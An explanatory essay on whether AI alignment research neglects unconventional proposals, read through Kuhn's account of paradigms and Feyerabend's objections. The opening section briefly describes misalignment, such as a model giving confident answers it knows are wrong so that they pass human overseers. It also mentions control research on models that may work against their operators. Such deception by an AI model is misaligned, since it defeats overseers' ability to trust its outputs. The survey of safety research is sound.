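# Kuhn, Feyerabend and the Neglect of Unconventional AI Safety Proposals

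## What is the complaint about neglected AI safety proposals?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend. It began as a small, mostly theoretical subject and is now largely experimental, and AI companies and a few philanthropic funders pay for most of it. As the field has grown, so has the complaint that alignment researchers overlook proposals whose concepts or methods differ from their own. Some critics draw on Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, twentieth-century philosophers of science who disagreed about whether a science benefits from ignoring work that does not fit its established concepts and methods.

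Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, uses "AI safety" for the whole effort to prevent harm from AI, including company procedures and government standards. "Alignment" is one technical problem within that effort, that of ensuring that the objectives and behaviour of highly capable systems stay compatible with human values, even in the worst case. Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, define the corresponding failure, misalignment, as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. In their example, a model gives confident answers that pass the scrutiny of human overseers, even though it has the information that the answers are wrong. Such oversight gets harder as the gap widens between what the system can do and what its overseers can check.

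### What alignment researchers do

Most of the work at the end of 2026 consists of experiments on current language models. Its main kinds are these:

- In alignment training, developers shape a model's behaviour by rewarding the answers that human or AI judges prefer, or by training the model on a written statement of values.
- Researchers on scalable oversight look for ways to supervise models on tasks that people cannot check unaided, for instance by having two models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge.
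- Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, and those in its most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, try to explain behaviour by the network's internal parts and computations.
- Evaluators and "red teams" test whether a model can do dangerous things, and whether someone who sets out to provoke bad behaviour will get it.
- Researchers on control assume that a model may be working against its operators, and design monitoring and restrictions that still let them get useful work out of it.
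- Others study misalignment itself, often by deliberately training small "model organisms" that misbehave and then looking for the cause.
- In automated alignment research, AI agents do some of the work; in August 2026 Anthropic published a study of whether such agents could train away failures like deception and flattery, a task its researchers picked partly because public benchmarks already measure success at it.

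AI companies and the largest funders mostly support research of these kinds, which together make up mainstream alignment work. Smaller groups work on other approaches. One is agent foundations, which is mathematical and conceptual research on what goals, agency and reasoning are, meant to apply to any sufficiently capable AI. Another is safety by construction, whose proponents want, for example, a "gatekeeper" program that lets an AI take only actions that can be proved safe. A proposal is unconventional here if its concepts or methods differ from those of mainstream alignment work, whatever its merits.

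The proportions are hard to measure. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a map of the field by the research group Arb Research, sorts about 800 links by topic. It lists 57 outputs for the year under assorted red-teaming and 44 under sparse coding, a single technique within interpretability, against 10 under agent foundations. It estimates that there are more than 500 full-time posts "in some sense" for adjusting models' behaviour through training, across most of the big companies. The compilers spent about two hours on each entry and concede that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", by which they mean things one can already write a paper about. A proposal is legible when the people who decide can understand and assess it with the means they have. The best available count of the field therefore probably underrepresents the proposals that the complaint concerns.

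### Who decides what counts as good work

No single body controls the resources for AI safety work, but AI companies control the most. They have the money for salaries, the computing power and access to the largest models, and they decide whether a safety method goes into a product. A commenter under *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment*, a 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong, observes that outside organisations have less access to big models, and especially to the means to train them. Companies also have stated preferences about method. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that developers will build very powerful AI by 2030, so they concentrate on measures that engineers can easily add to how models are currently built. They grant that other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but doubt that those approaches will be ready in time.

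Grant-makers decide which independent researchers can work at all. In 2025 the largest of them, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), listed the research areas it favoured in *A Call for AI Safety Research*. It expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, on anything from credits for using commercial models to seed money for new organisations. Such a list steers applicants before anyone reads their proposals. But the funder also looks for work that others miss. *Coefficient Giving*, a page by the research training programme MATS, describes a placement with the funder whose tasks include rating possible projects for importance, neglectedness and tractability, and pitching "important neglected work" to people who might take it up.

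Academic careers depend on the citations and credentials that come from formal publication in conferences and journals. MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), in *An Alignment Journal coming soon*, announced a new journal because they think existing venues serve foundational research badly. In a later post, the Alignment Journal team wrote that traditional journals are slow and their editors often do not know the alignment literature; that machine-learning conferences favour short-term gains in capability and draw on a rushed pool of reviewers; and that workshops filter poorly and do not count as formal publication. Founders of a journal have an incentive to find fault with existing venues, though, and conferences are not closed to alignment research. Language Log's *Alignment* reproduces a call for papers in which AAAI, a long-established AI conference, opened a special alignment track for its 2026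 meeting.

The new Alignment Journal will also have limits. When asked whether it would take very speculative philosophy, a member of the team answered that "even a slight perception of softness could hurt us in the beginning". In the second half of 2026, the journal was inviting selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October.

Government institutes can give proposals official standing, and their staff also have influence in other organisations. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, sits on the new journal's advisory board. Governments are also customers. Three American defence and intelligence marketplaces list work by the software firm AE Studio as "awardable", which means it is eligible for a contract but not guaranteed one.

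Anyone can post an idea on online forums, chiefly LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and in principle find expert readers within hours, but those readers choose which ideas get their attention. The Alignment Journal team calls the forums' feedback extremely uneven and says deep expert review is rare except on the most popular posts. Universities also give reviewers little credit for this feedback.

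Approval from any of these sources seldom means that somebody else has repeated the work. In a pilot study, Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team test of its central claim. Only one person coded the papers, and with a sample of ten, the true share citing such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. If the pattern holds, conventional work gains approval for its plausibility and method more often than for verified results.

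### Three versions of the complaint

Outsiders say that the field dismisses their frameworks without engaging with them. Andy Williams, an independent researcher, proposes "decentralized collective intelligence", a scheme for spreading the oversight of AI across many people and machines that exchange meanings as well as data. Williams (2025) argues in *Why Linear AI Safety Hits a Wall* that laboratories want demonstrated results before they fund a new approach, but this one needs large pilots before it can produce any. *What areas of AI safety and alignment research are largely ignored?*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that whole classes of work are neglected, including theory without experiments, decentralised methods and high-risk ideas, because the community insists on empirical evidence and validates by consensus. Williams (2025) develops the complaint most fully in *Epistemic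 Closure and the Irreversibility of Misalignment*, which presents a model in which successive filters make many proposals "illegible to existing evaluation systems".

Insiders have a different grievance, that their own colleagues have left the hardest problems for easier ones. *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment* is by two AI safety researchers who point out that they don't work on alignment themselves, by which they mean making sure that AI systems far more capable than people share human values or follow human instructions. They write that most of the community works on evaluations, risk assessment, control, policy and demonstrations. They don't call this a mistake, but others do. In an older post, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went through then-current research proposals to explain why so little work addresses a problem that Soares regards as central,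 namely that a system's abilities may at some point extend to new situations much further than its alignment does. Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, accuses most of the field of streetlighting, that is, working on what is easy to study instead of what matters most.

The *PSA* post and its leading reply disagree about how many people are working on the hard problem, though this may be partly a dispute about words. The reply, which another commenter credits to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, counts "a few hundred people" in direct alignment work and argues that incremental improvements to present models may well carry over to stronger ones. By that count, plenty of people are working on the hard problem in steps. But the reply agrees with the post that machine-learning researchers, policy makers and the effective altruism community underrate foundational work, and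 says this is predictable.

The third version comes from research groups that think many plausible approaches remain untried. AE Studio, which runs a programme devoted to such approaches, holds that talent and funding "concentrate on a handful of consensus agendas". It put this more bluntly on an earlier version of its site: "No one's really tried yet." In its December 2023 agenda, the group reasoned that the dominant approaches may be at a local maximum, better than anything similar but not the best available. If so, exploring many neglected approaches could do more good than further work on the dominant ones, even if each has only a small chance of success. This neglect could arise without anyone behaving badly. One of the group's guesses is that the field is full of mathematicians and computer scientists, who see little of the latest cognitive science.

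Evidence for one version of the complaint is not evidence for the others. For example, insiders cite agent foundations as work the field has neglected, but its researchers have forum readers, their own conference series (ILIAD) and high priority at the new journal, all of which an outsider with an unfamiliar vocabulary lacks.

### Four things that "neglect" can mean

Much of the argument conflates situations with different causes. In the simplest case, nobody has read the proposal, so its merits cannot explain its neglect. The explanation must lie in how busy people choose what to open, which may depend on the author's name, the length, the vocabulary or the venue. MacKinlay and Riedel treat reviewers' attention as the scarce resource of the whole system. Even inclusion in a survey of the field does not prove that anyone looked closely at the work. A commenter writing for AE Studio reported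 that the entry on its work in the *Shallow review* had working links to three outputs but gave all three made-up titles.

Rejecting a proposal after reading it is different from ignoring it. One reader of Williams's post on LessWrong thought that its specific claims partly checked out, but called its insights fairly mundane and asked for a version with the mathematics written out. The reader later posted a comment, drafted by the AI model Claude, that asked for pseudocode and numerical predictions. Williams answered that demanding specific, mathematical arguments might itself shut out valuable insights. The two disagreed about the standard a proposal should meet, so anyone explaining the rejection has to show either that the reader's standard is a fair test of any proposal or that it suits only familiar ones.

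Sometimes experts agree that an idea deserves work, but nobody funds it. According to the reply credited to Christiano, investment in foundations and methods that could scale indefinitely is welcome, but much more has gone into incremental improvement. Such ideas were not rejected, so there are no hostile reviews to analyse. The explanation is more likely to lie in budgets, the supply of people able to do the work, and the weight that funders give to tractability when choosing between several good applications.

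Finally, a funder may pay for research that AI companies never use. A possible example is "provably safe architectures" in AE Studio's 2023 agenda, which are AI designs whose safety could be proved mathematically. The agenda says they might carry a high "alignment tax", meaning the performance or money that a developer gives up for safety. A company that favours whatever fits its current way of building models, as Google DeepMind does, could admire such a design and never build it. Engineering costs, deadlines and competition would be enough to explain that outcome, and a better reviewing system would not change it.

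### Why Kuhn and Feyerabend come into it

Thomas Kuhn, an American historian and philosopher of science, argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that a paradigm guides research in a mature science. A paradigm is a model achievement together with the shared concepts, methods and standards built on it. Kuhn thought that researchers working under a paradigm make progress partly by ignoring work that does not fit it.

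Paul Feyerabend, an Austrian-born philosopher who knew Kuhn and argued with him, replied that this exclusion hides the evidence that would show a framework's limits. He advised scientists to develop theories that conflict with the accepted theory, even when that theory is doing well.

Kuhn's and Feyerabend's arguments appeal to people whose proposals have been ignored. Kuhn explains how competent, honest judges could pass over good work because their training gives them no use for it. Feyerabend gives a reason to think this neglect harms the field. Neither argument shows that any particular neglected proposal is right, because a community that ignores whatever does not fit its training will ignore bad ideas along with good ones.

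Alignment researchers already use Kuhn's vocabulary. Wentworth had hoped alignment would move from a "pre-paradigmatic" to a "paradigmatic" stage, and AE Studio's 2023 agenda called the field "still-probably-preparadigmatic". In Kuhn's account, the schools of a pre-paradigmatic science share no model achievement and dispute the fundamentals. If that still describes alignment research, the field has no paradigm that could exclude proposals, and anyone who blames a paradigm for their neglect needs to explain how it could be responsible.

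## How does a paradigm shut out anomalous work, according to Kuhn?

Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, traces the idea of a paradigm to a year he spent among social scientists at the end of the 1950s. Trained as a physicist, he was struck by how openly his new colleagues disagreed about which problems and methods were legitimate. He doubted that physicists or chemists had firmer answers, yet they seldom argued about such questions. He concluded that natural scientists differ because they have paradigms, which supply them with model problems and solutions. Kuhn calls research that builds on a paradigm and takes it for granted "normal science". Most scientists do it for their whole careers, and it accounts for most of the exclusion of anomalous work that he describes.

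### A model achievement and the training built on it

According to *The Route to Normal Science*, the book's second chapter, an achievement can serve as a paradigm only if it is striking enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from its competitors and open-ended enough to leave them many problems to solve. The chapter's most developed example is electricity. In the early eighteenth century there were almost as many theories of electricity as there were leading experimenters. Some treated attraction as fundamental and repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound, others treated the two as equally fundamental, and still others thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors. Several in this last group tried to bottle the fluid, which led to the Leyden jar, a glass vessel that stores charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar won over most of the next generation,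 although his theory never fully explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. In Kuhn's account, a new paradigm's success is largely still to come, and normal science is the work of achieving it.

Electricians who shared Franklin's theory no longer had to defend their foundations in every book. They could write short articles for one another, build special equipment and study a few effects in detail. But the theory also defined the field more narrowly. Jean-Antoine Nollet, the most influential electrician on the Continent at mid-century, kept to the older view and, as Franklin put it, "lived to see himself the last of his Sect". *The Route to Normal Science* explains that a profession stops counting such people as members and then ignores their work. This is the bluntest exclusion in Kuhn's account, and it applies to people who keep a displaced view rather than to newcomers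 with a fresh one.

Kuhn used the word "paradigm" loosely, and one sympathetic reader counted at least twenty-two senses of it. In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn reduced these to two. One is everything a community shares, including its laws, models and values. The other, which is narrower and which he thought philosophically deeper, is the concrete solved problems, or "exemplars", from which students learn their field.

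Newton's second law, f = ma, shows why solved problems matter. A student can learn very little from the formula alone, because it is more a sketch of a law than a law. For a falling body it becomes mg = m(d²s/dt²), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and s the distance fallen. For a pendulum of length l at an angle θ it becomes mg sin θ = −ml(d²θ/dt²), and for a gyroscope the original formula is hard to recognise. Students often report that they understood a chapter perfectly but could not do the problems at the end. They overcome the difficulty when they see that a new problem resembles one they have already solved. Kuhn held that the exercises mainly teach students to see these resemblances, and that established researchers rely on the same ability. Christiaan Huygens analysed a solid pendulum by imagining it as a collection of Galileo's idealised ones, and Daniel Bernoulli later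 found a way to treat water flowing from a hole like Huygens's pendulum.

Science students read little except textbooks until they begin their own research, so they rarely meet competing approaches, which philosophy students have to weigh from the start. They accept theories on the authority of teacher and text. Kuhn called this education narrow and rigid, probably more so than any other except perhaps in orthodox theology, but also immensely effective. His 1959 conference paper "The Essential Tension" described it as a "dogmatic initiation in a pre-established tradition", but added that a successful scientist has to be both a traditionalist and an iconoclast. Because scientists learn by example, they can do excellent research and yet be little better than laypeople at stating the foundations of their field. A reviewer may therefore see at once that a proposal does not look like work in the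 field, but be unable to give a reason that its author would accept.

### Puzzles, and who takes the blame for failure

According to Kuhn, normal science consists of puzzles, which, like jigsaws, have a solution and rules about what counts as one. A random selection of pieces from two jigsaws would not test anyone's skill, because it might have no solution. Kuhn remarks that a cure for cancer and a lasting peace are often not puzzles in this sense, however much they matter. A paradigm gives researchers grounds for assuming that certain problems can be solved, and these are mostly the only ones they accept as scientific. They dismiss others as metaphysics, as the business of another discipline, or as too problematic to be worth the time. These may include socially important problems that the paradigm gives them no means of stating.

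This filter works before anyone has looked at the evidence, and Kuhn considered it a strength. Normal science advances quickly because its practitioners concentrate on problems they should be able to solve if they are ingenious enough. This closely resembles what Wentworth condemns in alignment research as streetlighting. But Kuhn was praising the habit in scientists who are mostly free from outside demands. He contrasted them with engineers and many doctors, who have to take on urgent problems whether or not they have the tools to solve them. If alignment research is more like medicine than astronomy, Kuhn's account may explain streetlighting but does not justify it.

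Everyone assumes that a puzzle has a solution, so they blame a failure to find it on the person who tried. Kuhn quotes the proverb about the poor carpenter who blames his tools. For sixty years after Newton's original calculation, his theory predicted only half of the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point in its orbit nearest the earth. A few people proposed changing the inverse-square law of gravitation, but nobody took them very seriously. In 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the law was fine and physicists had been making a mathematical mistake in applying it, so ignoring the proposals had done no harm.

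Researchers may also ignore results that they cannot connect to any theory. Some eighteenth-century experimenters measured electrical attraction with ordinary pan balances and got results that were neither consistent nor simple. Their colleagues largely ignored these results because they could not use them to develop a theory. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb later found a simple law because existing theory had led him to look for a force between point charges, and he built his apparatus to measure it. Kuhn would not call the earlier readings anomalies, because an anomaly must violate a fairly definite expectation created by the paradigm, and the earlier experimenters had no such expectation.

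### The red six of spades

Even a result that plainly violates expectations may go unnoticed. Kuhn illustrates this with an experiment that the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman published in 1949. They briefly showed people playing cards, one at a time. Many of the cards were ordinary, but some had the wrong colour, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts. Bruner and Postman showed each card repeatedly, for a little longer each time, and asked the subject after every exposure what it was. They stopped when the subject had named the card correctly twice in a row.

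Many people named most of the cards even at the shortest exposures, and everybody named them all at slightly longer ones. They were usually right about the ordinary cards, but they almost always mistook the altered ones for ordinary cards, without hesitation. For example, they called the black four of hearts a four of spades or a normal four of hearts. With more time, people began to sense that something was wrong. Some said of the red six of spades that the black had a red border. Most then saw what the card was, sometimes quite suddenly, and after two or three altered cards they had little trouble with the rest.

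A few subjects never adjusted. Even at forty times the average exposure needed to recognise normal cards, more than 10 per cent of the altered cards were not identified correctly. Some of those who failed became distressed, and one exclaimed that he was no longer sure what a spade looked like. Postman told Kuhn that he found the cards acutely uncomfortable to look at, although he knew about them in advance.

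Kuhn allowed that the experiment might be only a metaphor for scientific discovery, which is probably the safer reading. The subjects worked alone, saw the cards only briefly, and had nothing to lose by reporting an odd one. Scientists can look for months and compare notes, but they may also have years of their own results at stake. Still, the experiment shows that someone can miss an anomaly without being dishonest or stupid, and that a longer look usually helps. The expectation that misled people was sensible, because ordinary packs contain no red spades.

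### Metals that gain weight

In his history of combustion, Kuhn traces an anomaly that chemists at first dismissed but that later helped bring down their theory. For much of the eighteenth century, they attributed burning to phlogiston, a substance they believed escaped from a body as it burned. The theory explained why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do (all metals contained phlogiston) and why the volume of air in a closed vessel shrinks during combustion. But many metals gain weight when roasted, which is odd if they have lost phlogiston.

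A few Islamic chemists had known long before that metals gain weight when roasted. In the seventeenth century several investigators concluded from this that a roasted metal takes something up from the air, and Jean Rey, Robert Hooke and John Mayow developed theories of combustion by absorption from the atmosphere. These theories were on the right track, but few chemists took much notice. Kuhn thinks this indifference was reasonable at the time. Reactions could change a substance's colour, texture and volume, so they might also change its weight. Not all chemists regarded weight as the measure of how much matter a body contains, and most natural materials, such as wood, lose weight when burned.

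During the eighteenth century, chemists began to use the balance as a standard tool and learned to collect the gases that reactions give off, so they found more and more cases of weight gain. As they absorbed Newton's theory of gravitation, they also began to insist that more weight must mean more matter. Still, they did not abandon phlogiston. They suggested that it had negative weight, or that particles of fire entered the metal as the phlogiston left. By the early 1770s there were almost as many versions of the theory as there were chemists working on gases. Antoine Lavoisier was by then convinced that something was wrong with it, and in 1772 he recorded in a sealed note to the French Academy that burning bodies absorb part of the atmosphere.

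Two years later Joseph Priestley, a believer in phlogiston, heated red oxide of mercury and collected the gas. He first identified it as nitrous oxide, then in 1775 as common air with less phlogiston than usual. Lavoisier, who repeated the work, at first took the gas for unusually pure air. A standard test helped mislead them both. To check the quality of air, chemists mixed it with half its volume of nitric oxide over water and measured what was left. The new gas left about as much as they expected from ordinary air, so they classified it as ordinary air. Much later, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide, and almost nothing remained. Kuhn comments that by committing to the test, chemists had also committed to the view that no gas could behave as oxygen does.

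By 1777 Lavoisier had concluded that oxygen was a distinct substance and one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere. Within about a decade most chemists agreed that his theory of combustion fitted the facts better. Priestley never agreed, and he had arguments against it. At first the new theory could not explain the many other gases that chemists were discovering, and it could not account for burning hydrogen until they had worked out the composition of water. It also did not explain why metals are so alike, a question that phlogiston chemists had raised and answered.

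Chemists at first neglected both the weight gain and the theories of Rey, Hooke and Mayow. The weight gain later became an anomaly they could not ignore, because their improving methods kept turning up more cases of it. The theories did not get a sufficient hearing because, Kuhn thinks, they did not address a recognised problem in the chemistry of their day. He says much the same of Aristarchus, who proposed in the third century BC that the earth goes round the sun. Although Aristarchus was right, Kuhn sides with the people who neglected him, because the earth-centred system then had no failings that a sun-centred one might have repaired, and there was no obvious reason to take his proposal seriously. Kuhn therefore does not blame Greek dogmatism for the eighteen-century delay before the idea was taken up.

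### When an anomaly brings a crisis

Every theory faces anomalies all the time, and most never cause a crisis. In *The Response to Crisis*, the book's eighth chapter, Kuhn points out that a scientist who stopped to examine each one would seldom get significant work done. Physicists knew for a long time that Newton's theory got the motion of Mercury slightly wrong, but they set the problem aside. General relativity eventually solved it, though the problem had played no part in the crisis that preceded the new theory.

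Kuhn had no general rule for telling when scientists will take an anomaly seriously, but he named some circumstances that make this more likely. The anomaly may call a basic principle into question, or it may get in the way of something people need, as errors in astronomy did when Europeans wanted to reform the calendar. New techniques may make it harder to avoid, as they did with the weight that metals gain when roasted. Sometimes good researchers have tried to resolve it for too long without success. More and more of the field's leading researchers then turn to it, and each modifies the theory in a different way, until they no longer agree on what the theory is. They may start to argue about fundamentals and even to read philosophy. Wolfgang Pauli wrote to a friend that he wished he had been a film comedian and had never heard of physics, a few months before Werner Heisenberg showed the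 way to a new quantum theory.

A crisis can end without a revolution. Ordinary methods may solve the problem after all, or researchers may set it aside for a later generation with better tools. The paradigm is in danger only when somebody offers a replacement, because scientists do not give up one framework until they have another to work in. In 1969 Kuhn softened his position slightly, calling crisis the usual prelude to a revolution but not a necessary one. He added that a crisis may come from outside the community, for example from a new instrument such as the electron microscope.

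A rival theory usually starts out weak. Copernicus predicted the positions of the planets no better than Ptolemy had. According to Kuhn, a solution to the problem that caused the crisis persuades people most, especially if its predictions are more accurate. Kepler's tables of planetary motion won many astronomers over to the Copernican side. An unexpected prediction can be even more dramatic. Siméon Denis Poisson, an opponent of Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light, worked out that it implied a bright spot at the centre of a disk's shadow, which seemed absurd. When Fresnel demonstrated the spot, resistance to his theory in France collapsed.

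Such successes are rare, though, and someone has to develop the theory before it can have any. Its first supporters act largely on faith, perhaps guided by little more than a feeling that the new theory is neater than the old. They are often young or new to the field, though Kuhn thought this observation needed systematic study. The rest of the community wants the new theory to solve a recognised problem that nothing else can solve, and to preserve a large part of what the old paradigm could already do. Kuhn concluded that there would have been very few revolutions if hard-headed judges had considered only the problems a new theory had solved at the start. Even after the arguments have become strong, some opponents never convert, as the physicist Max Planck complained.

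### Why Kuhn defended resistance

Kuhn thought that scientists make so many discoveries partly because they are so reluctant to see or accept anything new. He made this argument at Oxford in 1961, in a paper with the deliberately provocative title "The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research", and the book develops the same thought.

Part of Kuhn's case for normal science is that researchers who trust their framework will spend years on detailed measurements that would otherwise seem pointless, and at least some of what they find proves permanent. This precision also makes failures visible, because researchers must know exactly what should happen to notice that it hasn't. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895 because a screen near his shielded apparatus glowed when it should not have. At least one other investigator had seen the same glow and discovered nothing. Kuhn also observes that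 several laboratories often make the same discovery at about the same time, which he takes as a sign that normal science had prepared them all for it.

Kuhn also defends resistance to new theories because switching to one takes so much effort. New theories are not hard to invent, but he compares adopting one to retooling a factory, which a manufacturer does only when necessary. Resistance keeps scientists from being "lightly distracted". It also means that an anomaly that finally overcomes it will have been tested against everything the old theory could do, and will affect scientists' core beliefs. The community has to ration its attention, since "most proposals for new theories do prove to be wrong". If everyone treated each anomaly as a crisis or took up each colleague's new theory, science would cease.

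But Kuhn adds that if nobody took such risks, there would be few revolutions or none. His solution is that scientists share the same broad values but weigh them differently, so a few will back a new idea while most carry on as before. This makes his defence of exclusion weaker than people sometimes assume, because the majority can safely ignore a proposal only if some competent minority is free to pursue it. Kuhn says very little about who would fund that minority.

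Kuhn's evidence is also limited, because the anomalies in the book are mostly ones that scientists eventually confronted, and those are the ones historians write about. An anomaly that researchers explained away for good, or never found because they never ran the experiment, would leave little trace. Kuhn considers the related question of whether scientists could have chosen a better theory if they had had other alternatives, and replies that there are no tools for answering it, which Feyerabend saw as the problem.

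### Comparing theories without a common measure

Several philosophers read Kuhn as saying that scientists choose between theories irrationally. They based this charge mainly on his account of incommensurability, the lack of a common measure between two frameworks whose concepts, problems and standards differ.

Supporters of rival paradigms may disagree about what a theory has to explain. Newton did not say what causes gravity. Followers of Descartes saw this as a serious failure because they wanted to explain every force by particles pushing on one another, but Newton's successors stopped asking for a cause. The two sides may also mean different things by the same words. Newton's mass is always conserved, while Einstein's can turn into energy, so the two theories do not quite describe the same quantity, even at low speeds, where they give nearly the same numbers. For many of Copernicus's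 contemporaries, a fixed position was part of what "earth" meant, so the idea of a moving earth seemed more mad than false.

Kuhn's most puzzling claim is that supporters of competing paradigms work "in different worlds", a phrase he admitted he could not explain further. He gives a modest example of what training can do. An investigator asked an eminent chemist and a distinguished physicist whether a single atom of helium is a molecule. Neither hesitated, but the chemist said yes, because it behaves like one in the theory of gases, while the physicist said no, because it has no molecular spectrum.

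The two sides can still talk. In the postscript, Kuhn compares them to speakers of different languages, who can learn to translate. They share their everyday vocabulary and most of their science, so they can find the words that cause trouble and work out what the other side would say about a given case. Kuhn warns that translation is uncomfortable and foreign to normal science, and a busy reviewer who suspects that a proposal is worthless has little reason to attempt it.

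The two sides also have standards in common. The postscript mentions them in scattered places, and Kuhn later collected them into a list of five in an essay called "Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice":

- Accuracy: the theory's predictions agree with observation, preferably in numbers.
- Consistency: the theory does not contradict itself or other theories that scientists currently accept.
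- Scope: it explains a wide range of things, including some that it was not designed to explain.
- Simplicity: it brings order to facts that would otherwise seem unconnected.
- Fruitfulness: it leads to new results and gives researchers further problems that they can solve.

Kuhn called these five criteria values rather than rules because they do not settle every case. People who share a value may apply it differently. Einstein found the inconsistency in the early quantum theory intolerable, whereas Niels Bohr expected ordinary research to clear it up. The values can also conflict. The early quantum theory was more accurate than its competitor but less consistent, and two scientists may disagree about which matters more without either having made a mistake. Kuhn insisted, however, that there are good reasons for preferring one theory to another, and that these accumulate and eventually decide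 the matter for the community as a whole. His account allows reasonable disagreement about a theory that does well on some of the five values, but it does not support a theory that does badly on all of them.

### Where the account stops

Neglect is not evidence that a proposal is right. The physicists who ignored amendments to Newton's law of gravitation behaved much like the chemists who ignored Mayow, but only the chemists missed something by doing so.

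An outsider's proposal for a new framework is at best a candidate to replace the paradigm, not an anomaly. Anomalies are results, usually found by people working within the paradigm, often with equipment they built for some other purpose. To make a case on Kuhn's terms, the proposal's author would have to point to a result that the accepted approach led people not to expect and cannot readily explain, and then show that the new framework deals with it. Being incompatible with the accepted approach is not enough, since every mistaken alternative is incompatible with it too.

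The account also applies mainly to fields that have settled on a paradigm. Before Franklin, an electrician whom one school ignored could turn to another or start his own, and no school could dictate what counted as electrical research. In 1969 Kuhn granted that early schools have paradigms of a sort, but not the kind that identifies challenging puzzles, gives clues to their solution and more or less guarantees that a clever researcher will succeed. So a school may well be closed to ideas that do not fit its assumptions, but it cannot close the whole field to them as Franklin's successors could. Whether alignment research has moved beyond the stage of competing schools is disputed.

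A school with most of the money might also shut out anomalous work through economic and institutional pressures, but Kuhn deliberately said little about these. One of his footnotes shows how much they can matter. Lord Rayleigh, already a well-known physicist, submitted a paper on some paradoxes of electrodynamics to the British Association, with his name accidentally missing from the manuscript. The Association at first rejected it as the work of some "paradoxer", then accepted it with profuse apologies when it learned who the author was.

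## What did Feyerabend object to, and what did he want instead?

Feyerabend read a draft of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* while he and Kuhn were colleagues at Berkeley, and he replied with four very long letters. Chang (2024), in *Feyerabend and Kuhn on Monism and Pluralism*, dates them to between May 1961 and some time in 1962, before the book appeared. Feyerabend published most of the same objections in *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970), his paper in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*. That volume collects papers about Kuhn's work and includes a reply by Kuhn.

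Feyerabend agreed with Kuhn that every theory always faces anomalies, that researchers need a theory to guide them, and that successive theories may be incommensurable. But he rejected the idea that a science does best when everyone in it works on one paradigm.

### Description or advice?

Feyerabend could not tell whether Kuhn was describing how scientists behave or recommending it. In a letter that Chang quotes, he called Kuhn's draft "ideology covered up as history". Feyerabend thought Kuhn was entitled to a view about how to run a science but should have argued for it openly. Instead, Kuhn let it seem to emerge from the historical facts, so that readers would absorb it without asking for reasons.

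By 1970, more than one social scientist had told Feyerabend that, after reading Kuhn, they finally knew how to turn their field into a science. Their recipe was to restrict criticism, reduce the number of comprehensive theories to one, and make restless colleagues conform and "do serious work".

Kuhn answered that readers should take his remarks as both description and advice, because an account of how and why science succeeds has consequences for how scientists should behave. He said that the social scientists had misunderstood him and that nobody can make a field mature by legislating agreement, although maturity is worth "waiting and struggling to attain".

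Gillies (2023), in *Feyerabend's Criticisms of Kuhn*, mostly sides with Kuhn but finds this answer inadequate. He asks us to imagine a field with three incompatible theories that the evidence supports about equally. Supporters of one theory hold the powerful positions, and they give jobs, promotions, grants and space in the leading journals only to people who accept it. After some years nearly everyone accepts the theory, and the field has a normal science. Politics outside science can have the same effect, as when Stalin's government imposed Trofim Lysenko's biology on Soviet researchers. Kuhn plainly did not admire such cases, but he needed a way to distinguish them from the normal science he admired.

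Gillies himself proposes that a paradigm deserves its dominance if observation and experiment have confirmed it much better than its competitors. This criterion easily separates Newton's mechanics from Lysenko's biology. But in Gillies's imaginary field, the evidence favours none of the three theories, so supporters of the winning theory would have no scientific justification for excluding the other two.

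### Scientists and safebreakers

Feyerabend argued that if Kuhn was only describing science, and if a tradition of solving puzzles is what distinguishes science from other activities, then organised crime is a science too. A professional safebreaker rarely explores the unknown, because he knows all the existing types of safe. He works out the peculiarities of the safe in front of him, often with special equipment, and if he fails, his colleagues blame him rather than the theory of electromagnetism. Crime also has revolutionaries, such as the bank robber John Dillinger, who rehearsed in life-size models of his target banks that he built on his farm.

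Feyerabend's serious point in the joke is that criminals know they are solving puzzles for money, whereas Kuhn had not explained what scientists are trying to achieve or whether normal science helps them achieve it. Chang thinks this is unfair because Kuhn did treat the ability to solve problems as an aim of science. But this hardly answers the objection, since safebreakers also get better at solving problems.

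In 1970, Feyerabend held that the highest value is the happiness and full development of individual human beings. He thought a science with many competing views would serve this value because people could follow their own inclinations and still contribute. Bschir (2024), in *Feyerabend's humanitarian pluralism and its relevance for science-based policy*, finds that Feyerabend often called single-theory science inhumane but never gave a systematic argument for this. Feyerabend's case for rival theories as a source of evidence does not depend on that charge.

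### Other routes to a revolution

Kuhn had also defended normal science by its results, arguing that scientists who push one paradigm as far as it will go eventually find the anomalies that overthrow it. Feyerabend replied in his second letter that anyone who welcomes crises for this reason must also welcome rival theories, since Kuhn admitted that these can cause crises too. He listed three sources of a crisis: nature fails to fit the theory, the theory conflicts with a successful alternative, or the theory is unclear in itself. He suspected that every crisis involves all three, and he could not find a crisis that scientists had reached solely by working on the dominant paradigm.

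Feyerabend also doubted that long periods of pure normal science had existed. He wrote that physicists in the middle third of the nineteenth century worked with at least three incompatible frameworks: mechanics, a theory of heat that made no assumptions about atoms, and the electrodynamics of Faraday and Maxwell. Einstein arrived at special relativity because Maxwell's theory conflicted with Newton's mechanics, and nobody would have noticed the conflict if each group had kept to its own puzzles. Most physicists may have done so, but Feyerabend thought the progress came from the minority who did not.

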